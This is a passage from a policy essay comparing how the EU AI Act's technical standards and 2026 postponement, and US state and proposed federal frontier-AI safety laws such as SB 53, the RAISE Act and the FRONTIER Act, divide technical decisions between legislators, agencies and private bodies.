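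Two private associations of national standards institutes, CEN and CENELEC, are meant to fill in that detail. People from the companies that will use the standards do much of the drafting. The Commission requests a standard, checks the result and lists it in the EU's Official Journal, which makes it a harmonised standard. Companies don't have to follow it, but if they do, the authorities must presume that they meet the requirements it covers. A company that prefers its own method has to prove that it is good enough. The presumption matters most for biometric systems such as face recognition, because their makers generally need a certificate from an approved outside assessor unless they have applied harmonised standards, in which case they may assess the systems themselves.

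The Act's system of harmonised standards resembles the American arrangement for accounting, in which a private board writes standards and a public regulator recognises them. Parliament or a national government can object to a harmonised standard, but the Commission decides whether to withdraw it. If the standards bodies fail to deliver, the Commission can write "common specifications", which carry the same presumption of conformity with the Act as harmonised standards.

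As Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*, the EU borrowed the AI Act's system of technical standards from its product-safety laws. The system works well for lifts, because engineers have long agreed on how to test a cable. They have no such agreement on how often hiring software may be wrong, or how much its error rates may differ between men and women. Those are partly policy choices, and the Act's general wording leaves them to private committees. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that industry's role in writing standards could weaken the Act's limits on AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little human supervision.

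### The code of practice and the compute threshold

Late in the negotiations, the legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Every maker of such a model must document it and have a policy for respecting copyright. If the model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also test it for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

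The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company training a model on 25,000 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would pass this threshold in about 12 days. The maker can try to show that its model does not pose systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing it.

The Commission can also change the compute threshold itself, whereas Congress had to pass a law to raise its $50 billion threshold for banks. The Commission might lower the threshold because better training methods let developers reach the same capabilities with fewer operations, or raise it because, as training runs grow, it also covers models well behind the leaders. The 2026 amendments did not change the threshold.

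Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office wrote a code of practice that explains how makers of general-purpose models can comply. They published it in July 2025, more than two months late but three weeks before the obligations began. Signing is voluntary. Most of the leading American developers signed, but Meta refused. The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the law that postponed the high-risk rules, states that codes "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Companies may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate. The same law removed the Commission's power to extend a code to the whole industry by formally approving it.

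### How Parliament and the Council control the Commission

The Commission would change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a measure by which it supplements a law or amends its non-essential parts. It can also use delegated acts to add uses to the high-risk list, but it may remove a use only if that does not lower the overall level of protection. This limit resembles the one-way clause in California's Proposition 24, except that it binds the Commission, and legislators can still weaken the list by ordinary law.

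Under Article 97 of the AI Act, the Commission must send each delegated act to Parliament and to the Council of national governments. Either can object within three months and can extend that period by another three. If neither objects, the act takes effect. The Commission's power to adopt such acts lasts five years and renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council opposes the renewal. Either can also revoke the power at any time, though delegated acts already in force remain valid.

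| | Disapproval resolution in the US | Objection to a delegated act under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must agree | Both houses and the president, or two thirds of each house | Parliament alone or the Council alone |
| Votes needed | Majority of those voting in each house | 361 of Parliament's 720 members, or 20 of 27 governments representing 65 percent of the EU's population |
| Timing | Usually after the agency has issued the rule, within 60 days of session | Before the act takes effect, within three to six months |
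| If legislators do nothing | The rule stands | The act takes effect |
| Later rules | The agency may not issue a rule that is "substantially the same" without a new law | The Commission may adopt a new version at once |

Parliament and the Council each have, in effect, the kind of veto that the US Supreme Court struck down in *Chadha*. The Commission cannot block an objection, so Parliament can stop an act at any point in the political cycle, whereas Congress usually has to wait for a change of president. An objection needs more votes in Europe, because members who abstain or are absent effectively count as votes against it.

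The Commission also gets more guidance when Parliament objects to an act than an American agency gets when Congress overturns its rule. Parliament's rules require members to give reasons for an objection, and members can ask the Commission for a new act that follows their recommendations.

### Hormone-disrupting pesticides and investment leaflets

Parliament used a veto of this kind in 2017 against scientific criteria for endocrine disruptors, chemicals that interfere with hormones. EU law barred pesticides with endocrine-disrupting properties if they could harm people, and it required the Commission to propose, by December 2013, criteria for identifying them. The Commission did not do so until 2016. Meanwhile, an EU court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by missing the same deadline for biocides, a group of products that includes disinfectants and insect repellents.

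The Commission's draft criteria for pesticides exempted some products designed to attack the hormones of pests. On 4 October 2017, Parliament rejected the draft by 389 votes to 235, just over the 376 votes it needed, because it held that the Commission had no power to create the exemption. The Commission dropped the exemption, and the rest of the criteria took effect in 2018. The criteria came under an older procedure than the one for delegated acts. It required the same majority but allowed Parliament to object only on limited grounds.

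The European Parliament also rejected a delegated act on investment products in September 2016, by 602 votes to 4. A new law required banks and insurers to give small investors a short leaflet on each product, and the EU's financial regulators had drafted the detailed rules. Members of Parliament thought the forecasts in the leaflets could mislead people, partly because even the "unfavourable" scenario could show a gain for a product that often lost money. The law was due to apply at the end of that year, but companies could not sensibly write the leaflets without the rules, so the legislators postponed it to January 2018.

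### Why the high-risk rules were not ready

The AI Act's high-risk rules had the same problem on a larger scale. In May 2023, before the Act was final, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025. The rules for Annex III uses were due to apply on 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. CEN and CENELEC missed their deadline, and in October 2025 they shortened their procedures, hoping to finish by late 2026.

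The European Commission also missed its 2 February 2026 deadline to give companies guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, and national governments were struggling to appoint enforcers, according to the National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission's Draft Guidelines*. The draft guidelines came out on 19 May, less than three months before the rules for high-risk systems were due to apply (Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026)).

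The European Commission had by then proposed a delay. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 19 November, would have linked the start of the high-risk rules to the standards. The rules would have applied to Annex III uses six months after the Commission formally decided that standards, common specifications or guidelines gave companies enough support, and to products twelve months after that decision. If the Commission made no such decision, the rules would have applied on fixed final dates.

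### Fixed dates instead of a link

Parliament and the Council both wanted a delay but rejected the link. The Council agreed its position on 13 March 2026, and two Parliament committees followed on 18 March (Niestadt, *Parliament's emerging position on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The full Parliament backed fixed dates on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2026). Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, after a disagreement over which regulated products the Act should cover directly had delayed it from late April (Mondaq, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The resulting law came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

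| | Original date | Commission's proposal | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the Commission's decision, or 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | Twelve months after the Commission's decision, or 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators thus turned the latest possible dates in the Commission's proposal into fixed dates. If the standards had been ready and the Commission had made its decision at the end of 2026, its proposal would have applied the Annex III rules about five months earlier than the final law does, and the product rules about seven months earlier. But fixed dates let companies and national authorities plan ahead, and the Commission cannot influence the start date by choosing when to declare the tools ready.

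The delay also exempts systems first sold before the new dates from the high-risk rules, unless their makers later change the design significantly. A company that launches a hiring program in November 2027 can go on selling the same version without ever meeting the requirements. The exemption may not last long, since companies update AI products often. Makers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if the design does not change.

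### The case for and against the delay

Supporters of the delay argued that without standards, companies would spend heavily on compliance and could still get it wrong. Authorities in 27 countries would also have interpreted "appropriate" accuracy in different ways, and some countries had not yet appointed an authority. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that the delay was "not about backing down from the rules", according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* (2026), an article by a law firm, described the August 2026 date as unrealistic for many businesses.

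Opponents of the delay could reply that the Act's requirements never depended on the standards. A company can manage risks, keep records and test for bias without a presumption of compliance. People whom software rejects for a job or loan will wait another 16 months for protections legislators agreed in 2024. In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked whether some duties, such as those on transparency, could keep their original date. Critics also saw industry influence behind the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause.

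The Commission did little to measure what the public would lose through the delay. It estimated that its package of amendments would save between €297 million and €433 million. But it carried out no full impact assessment, because it called the changes technical and saw "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". Yet within four months Parliament and the Council had chosen a different option for the package's most important date.

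### Override or late experts

The postponement happened mainly because the experts had not finished the standards on time. In the American cases, Congress cancelled a finished ergonomics rule and reinstated a finished wolf delisting, whereas the European legislators had no finished standard to overrule. They delayed their own requirements and, at least on paper, kept nearly all of them. Even the institutions that wanted strict rules accepted that the supporting documents were missing.

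Some changes in the 2026 law were policy choices about who should regulate what, and standards bodies would not have made them unnecessary by finishing on time. The legislators moved machinery out of the Act's direct coverage and told the Commission to write matching requirements into the machinery law by August 2028. Machinery makers had long complained about having to follow two sets of rules. The legislators also excluded software that only improves a product's convenience or efficiency from the definition of a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The law also tightened the Act by banning AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent.

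The Commission could also have written common specifications itself, which the Act allows when a standards body misses its deadline. That deadline passed in April 2025, but the Commission published no specifications and proposed a postponement seven months later. It may have judged that writing them would take as long as waiting for the standards, since it would have faced the same hard questions about acceptable risk with fewer specialists to answer them.

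### Laws that depend on unwritten standards

Legislators who rely on future standards give the drafters some control over when the law begins to apply. The drafters work by consensus, and some of them represent companies that would gain from a later start. Slow drafting can be innocent when the subject is new, but a company that wants more time can also prolong a technical discussion instead of persuading a parliament. The Commission's proposal to link the law's start to the standards would have built this incentive to delay into the law, although the proposal's final dates limited the effect. A fixed date removes the incentive only if legislators are willing to let the law apply without the standards, and they were unwilling to do so in 2026.

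The rules for general-purpose models started on time in August 2025, even though their code of practice was late. The firm date and the narrower task both seem to have helped. The code had to guide only a few large companies, none of which needed a certificate from an outside assessor before selling a model. The high-risk rules cover far more companies, many of them small, in dozens of industries.

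Speed also affects whether the standards will fit the technology. The high-risk rules will first apply at least four and a half years after the Commission's request in May 2023. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act was designed for AI systems whose risks stay fairly stable after release, and that agents already don't fit that description. A late standard may therefore describe how to test systems that companies no longer build.

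A statute could prepare for late standards by requiring the regulator to publish interim specifications, say a year before the rules take effect, if the standards bodies have not delivered. Companies could follow these until the standards were ready. The preamble to the 2026 law says the Commission should have supporting measures in place "in due time", but the law sets no date for common specifications and no consequence for delay. If the standards are still incomplete in the autumn of 2027, legislators will have to choose between enforcing the rules without them and postponing the rules a second time.

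## Safety rules for frontier AI developers in the United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers, the companies that train the largest AI models, but federal agencies have written almost no binding safety rules for these companies. Congress therefore has few expert regulatory decisions to override. Its members are debating whether a federal law should preempt the three state laws and what should replace them.

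### What the states wrote into law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* gives both definitions. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, roughly those of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. It must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish and justify the new version within 30 days, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

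The statute lists the subjects a framework must cover and leaves the content to the developer. For example, a developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model could cause a catastrophe, but it chooses those thresholds itself. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards". The developer, rather than the legislature or an agency, therefore makes the most important technical judgement.

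Only the legislature can change who is covered. The California Assembly committee explained that an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general update the definition of a large developer by rulemaking. The final law removed that power and instead requires the Department of Technology to send the legislature recommended changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The Governor of California (2025) listed this duty under "responsiveness" when he announced the law, though the department can only advise.

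California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations may go out of date quickly. *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*, from the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, notes that algorithms have often doubled in efficiency every 16 months. At that pace, efficiency would double three times in four years, and a developer could then match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 1.25 × 10²⁵, which would put the newer model outside the law.

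New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but complained that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In March 2026 she signed an amended version that copies California's thresholds. It also requires the same frameworks and the same reports on new models, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

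New York gives its regulator more power than California does. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can issue regulations, including ones that add reporting and publication duties. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. The statute sets the thresholds and the 72-hour limit, and the office can only recommend changes to them.

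Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

### Federal pressure on the states

The federal government has mostly asked companies to act voluntarily. In September 2026, the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on measures such as internal and external auditors, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before a company releases a model, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

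Opponents of state AI regulation first tried to stop it through Congress, by adding a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a 2025 budget bill that senators could not filibuster. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The margin exaggerates how many senators oppose all preemption, since Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. But the moratorium would have barred state laws without creating a federal one, and hardly any senators were willing to defend that in a separate vote.

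The administration then tried to act without Congress. Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it barred states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal law would implicitly displace conflicting state AI laws. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no power to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right that a policy statement or an executive order cannot do this alone, because preemption has to come from a federal statute or a binding rule that a statute authorises.

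Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act before any judge had ruled on it. The act covered software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, not frontier models. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies on notices to consumers, and EPIC complained that it removed many safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits probably hastened the change, but Polis had also expressed reservations when he signed the original act, and the legislature had already postponed it.

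Federal pressure had mixed results elsewhere. In February the White House wrote to Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Republican state representative Doug Fiefia's bill to make large developers publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). He plans to bring the bill back. New York completed the RAISE Act three months after the executive order, and Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law over the objections of a technology trade group.

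### The FRONTIER Act

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It combined federal safety duties with a three-year freeze on state laws about how companies build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the frontier provisions are the most important part of the draft for many developers. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads a group campaigning for AI rules, called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake", Roll Call (2026) reported.

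According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), the sponsors then split the draft into 11 bills so that each could go to the committee responsible for its subject. The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Obernolte hoped for a floor vote in December. If the bill does not pass before January, a member will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

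The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as the states and then classifies developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has had revenues above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test would cover a start-up that spends billions before it earns much, which California's revenue test would miss.

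A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the rules after public notice and comment. The Commerce Secretary would appoint this official. The bill sets no fixed term or protection from dismissal, and the Supreme Court would probably not have allowed either after *Slaughter*. Within 180 days, the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for the frameworks, and would then review them every year.

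| Detail | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | 10²⁶, in statute | 10²⁶, in statute | 10²⁶, which an official may raise by rule |
| Content of frameworks | Company decides, within a list of subjects | Company decides, within the same list | Company decides, above minimums that an official sets |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
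| Outside checks | No audit required | No audit required | Yearly audit, plus a licensed verifier for the largest companies |

The Under Secretary must set the thresholds to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, taking account of gains in efficiency, but the bill permits only increases. If better algorithms make smaller training runs dangerous, the Under Secretary would have to conclude that the threshold is too high but could not lower it. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold.

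### Licensed verifiers and their single standard

Very large developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Under Secretary. Applicants would propose their own tests, benchmarks and methods, and explain how they would keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would grant a licence only after finding the applicant independent of the AI industry and every element of its plan adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if, for example, technology made the methods obsolete.

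A verifier would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will carry out the recommended corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the plan is enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The verifier could not stop a release, and the bill would fine developers for failures such as refusing access or not responding, but not for a poor result. However, the Under Secretary's licensing rules would have to cover when corrective action becomes mandatory.

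All verifiers would apply the same standard, which the bill calls "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A developer meets it if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. If a verifier values a model's benefits at $30 billion and sees a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. If another verifier puts the chance at 1 in 200, the expected loss is $50 billion and the model fails.

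No experiment can settle the probability of an event that has never happened, so two honest verifiers may disagree by that much. The standard would also allow a model that becomes ten times as useful to become ten times as dangerous and still pass, even if the people in danger are not the people who benefit. Many voters might reject that policy choice. The Delaney clause had the opposite fault, since it gave no weight to benefits. Under this standard, Congress would require that risks be weighed against benefits but let private firms decide how much each counts.

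A developer would also choose and pay its verifier, which gives it a reason to look for a lenient one. The bill addresses this with conflict-of-interest rules, licence revocation, and a yearly GAO report on whether the verifiers are independent. But it weakens another safeguard by making verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for deaths or serious injuries that a plaintiff can prove, by clear and convincing evidence, resulted from wilful misconduct. The accounting standards board is also a private body doing public work, but it writes a single set of standards, in public, for every company.

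### Emergency orders and the courts

The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary but would not need their agreement, so a political appointee could restrict a model against the specialist's advice or decline to restrict one when the specialist advises it.

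The process starts with a provisional order, which the Secretary can issue on a preliminary judgement and without a technical assessment. It lasts at most 45 days. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request and must show adequate evidence for the order. A final order requires written findings and, if the Secretary has published relevant test methods, an assessment that applies them. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on fresh findings. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who does so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

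Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore wait up to 45 days before a judge considered whether the evidence was sound. The federal district court in Washington would then apply the usual deferential test, asking whether the final order was arbitrary or unlawful. That delay is long for a company with a product to sell, but a judge who could suspend the order on the first day would have to decide without the evidence, and a wrong decision might do great harm.

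No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days, but the bill gives it no special power to cancel one.

### The clause on state laws

Section 9 of the bill would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary*, published by the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the section's targets. But the bill does not define "new", so a state could argue that the ban does not cover duties it enacted before the federal law.

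The clause also reaches further than the federal duties, because its part on incident reporting applies to any AI model, including those below 10²⁶ operations. A state could not require the developer of a smaller model to report a dangerous failure, even though the federal law would not require it either. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the bill, raises the possibility that the federal version will not survive review. If a court struck down the verification scheme and left section 9 standing, states could not fill the gap. The commentary also notes that the bill drops the June draft's protections for whistleblowers, so an employee could report an incident through the new federal channel and then lose their job.

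Industry argues for preemption on the grounds of cost. States considered 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group. The CCIA estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through tax revenue from faster growth, but that figure depends on its own assumptions about how fast companies adopt AI. Its president, Matt Schruers, argues more modestly that differing state definitions are hardest on small companies. His argument applies poorly to the frontier laws, which cover only a few very rich companies and have nearly identical frameworks in California and New York.

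On 19 November Trahan released a revised summary that changes section 9 to "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Her version would also add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. She has not released the full text.

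If federal law sets a floor, someone must decide whether a state law is more protective. The RAISE Act gives developers the same 72 hours to report an incident as the federal bill, but it counts stolen model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as an incident only if death or injury results, while the federal bill counts any theft. New York's regulator, however, can add reporting duties later. A court might strike out New York's definition if it compared single provisions, but keep it if it compared whole laws. The Clean Air Act avoids some of this trouble by having EPA judge California's car standards as a group.

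### A new agency, or a ban

Other proposals would leave far more decisions to a regulator. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. The Standard reports that the act would cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, and that the department's secretary would adjust that threshold every year. Development of such systems would stop until the department was fully staffed and had issued its safety rules.

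Under this default, the usual overrides, such as Congress refusing to fund the department or the president leaving its posts empty, would not end the pause. Opponents could not weaken the law by denying the agency money or staff, whereas opponents of the Medicare payment board were able to leave it without members. But a president who supported the pause could also prolong it by never finishing the hiring, even though nobody had voted for a permanent halt.

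Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes several narrower ideas. Senator Mark Warner would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement laboratory, lead AI model testing. Representative Ted Lieu would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Homeland Security Secretary order a shutdown. Abdul El-Sayed, a senator-elect from Michigan, wants an independent AI safety agency, although the law would now do little to protect its independence from the president.

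### A hypothetical release test

None of these bills has passed, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose that in 2027 Congress lets an office in the Commerce Department write AI safety rules, and in March 2028 the office issues one. Before releasing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a developer must test it on 200 hacking tasks, and may not release it if it solves more than 20. Choosing tasks that measure hacking ability is technical work, but setting the limit at 20 is partly a policy choice, like setting the cut-off for protecting a bird population.

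Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 from January 2027, and 56 Senate seats to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. If every Republican voted to cancel the rule, they would still need about 45 House Democrats for a majority. In the Senate they would need 16 Democrats to end a filibuster, but only seven to pass a fast-track disapproval resolution, or six if the vice president broke a tie. Democrats would already have the simple majorities to overturn a weak rule, but if the president vetoed the measure, they would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him.

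If the test were in an agency rule, the easiest way to cancel it would be the Congressional Review Act, which requires only 51 votes in the Senate. The office could then not issue a test that was "substantially the same". It might try again with 300 new tasks and a limit of 40, but until the courts define the phrase, nobody could be sure that was different enough. The next Congress and a new president could also cancel a rule issued late in 2028. A decision to block one particular model would normally be an order, which the Act does not cover, although the Senate's treatment of California's waivers in 2025 shows how a majority can get around this.

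An ordinary statute or a spending rider would need 60 senators to end debate. If the office itself ran the tests and a rider only barred it from spending money on them, companies still could not legally release untested models, and nobody could test them. To let companies release untested models, Congress would also have to suspend the requirement. Congress could also leave the test unchanged and exempt some developers by raising the threshold to 10²⁷ operations. A cut to the office's budget might need only 51 senators, if it qualified for the reconciliation procedure.

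If Congress wrote the 200 tasks and the limit of 20 into law, the Congressional Review Act would not apply, and repeal would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president's signature. Neither the president nor the office could revise the test, though the president could enforce it weakly. Developers could train their models to avoid failing a published list of tasks, and new methods of attack would make the list incomplete. Only Congress could update it, and Congress took 38 years to lift the eight-second limit on seat-belt buzzers, a much simpler technology.

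Suppose instead that the FRONTIER Act is law and a licensed verifier uses the 200 tasks to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate. Congress could not use a disapproval resolution against the verifier's method, because the method is part of a private firm's licence application and not a rule. It could still disapprove the Under Secretary's licensing rules with the votes of 51 senators. It could also pass a rider forbidding spending on licences. Under the bill, developers need not hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable licence is issued, so a rider passed before that licence could postpone the entire scheme.

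Pressure might weaken safety testing without any vote. In 2009 the accounting standards board changed its rules within three weeks of a single congressional hearing, even though it had its own levy and a public procedure. A verifier that depends on fees from a few large clients could quietly drop the hardest tasks, and the public would see only a redacted report. But a verifier could also add harder tasks within days, without waiting for a public comment period.

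**The test in state law.** If California required the test, Congress would need 60 senators and the president to preempt it. Section 9 as introduced would stop the state from requiring an outside body to certify a model before release. It is less clear that the clause would cover a law requiring the developer to run the test itself and hold back a model that fails, since such a law does not require disclosure, an outside audit or an incident report. Trahan's floor would preserve both kinds of law if a court found them more protective. California's legislature could repeal the test with an ordinary bill.

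| Where Congress or a state puts the test | Senators needed for fast disapproval | Senators needed to end debate on another statute or a rider | Who else could change the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | 51 | 60 | The agency, by a new rule |
| Federal statute | Not available | 60 | Nobody |
| Verifier's method | 51, against the licensing rules only | 60 | The verifier, within its licensed plan |
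| State law | Not available | 60, to preempt it | The state's legislature |

Every route in the table also needs a House majority and, unless Congress overrides a veto, the president's signature.

### Who should hold the technical detail

The main argument for keeping tests and numbers out of statute is that they may need to change quickly. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that, at a panel on 1 December, Fiefia objected to the proposed three-year freeze on state laws by saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The same objection applies to a compute threshold or a list of hacking tasks that only Congress can amend. An agency or a verifier can also keep some of its test questions secret from the companies it examines, which would be impossible if the questions were written into statute.

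Legislators still have good reasons to decide some of the details themselves, because thresholds determine who must obey the law and pass marks determine how much danger the public has to accept. California's legislature seems to have reasoned this way when it kept control of the definitions and asked its technology department only for advice. Schruers said at the panel that lawmakers first need to define what an AI audit would measure and against which standards. The FRONTIER Act addresses this in a single sentence weighing benefits against risks, which leaves nearly all of those decisions to the verifiers. EPIC's director, Alan Butler, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI, and an agency that lacks them cannot claim much deference for its judgement.

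The statute could reasonably specify the harms, the maximum acceptable risk and the deadline for having a test ready, and leave the agency to choose and revise the test's tasks. The agency should be able to lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. Congress could still override the agency, but it would be easier to see whether members were rejecting the test or the level of risk.

Members who want to dispute a test result also need someone to check it. Congress had its own Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it defunded the office in 1995, and GAO has since built up a smaller science team. In November 2026, more than two dozen House members from both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to use members' contacts in industry, government and the intelligence services to assess the causes of AI incidents. These contacts can help in an emergency, but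 many work for the companies or agencies whose conduct is in question. Permanent technical staff could rerun the 200 hacking tasks and tell members whether the testing office had scored a model correctly.

Having technical staff would not make members of Congress follow the evidence. Congress created a committee to judge the Tellico Dam, then overrode its unanimous decision within months. Staff would also need access to the models and test results, which the FRONTIER Act does not provide. Under the bill, a state attorney general who opts in would receive the verifiers' reports. Congress would receive copies of emergency orders and a yearly summary of incidents without company names, and its committees would have to ask for the rest.
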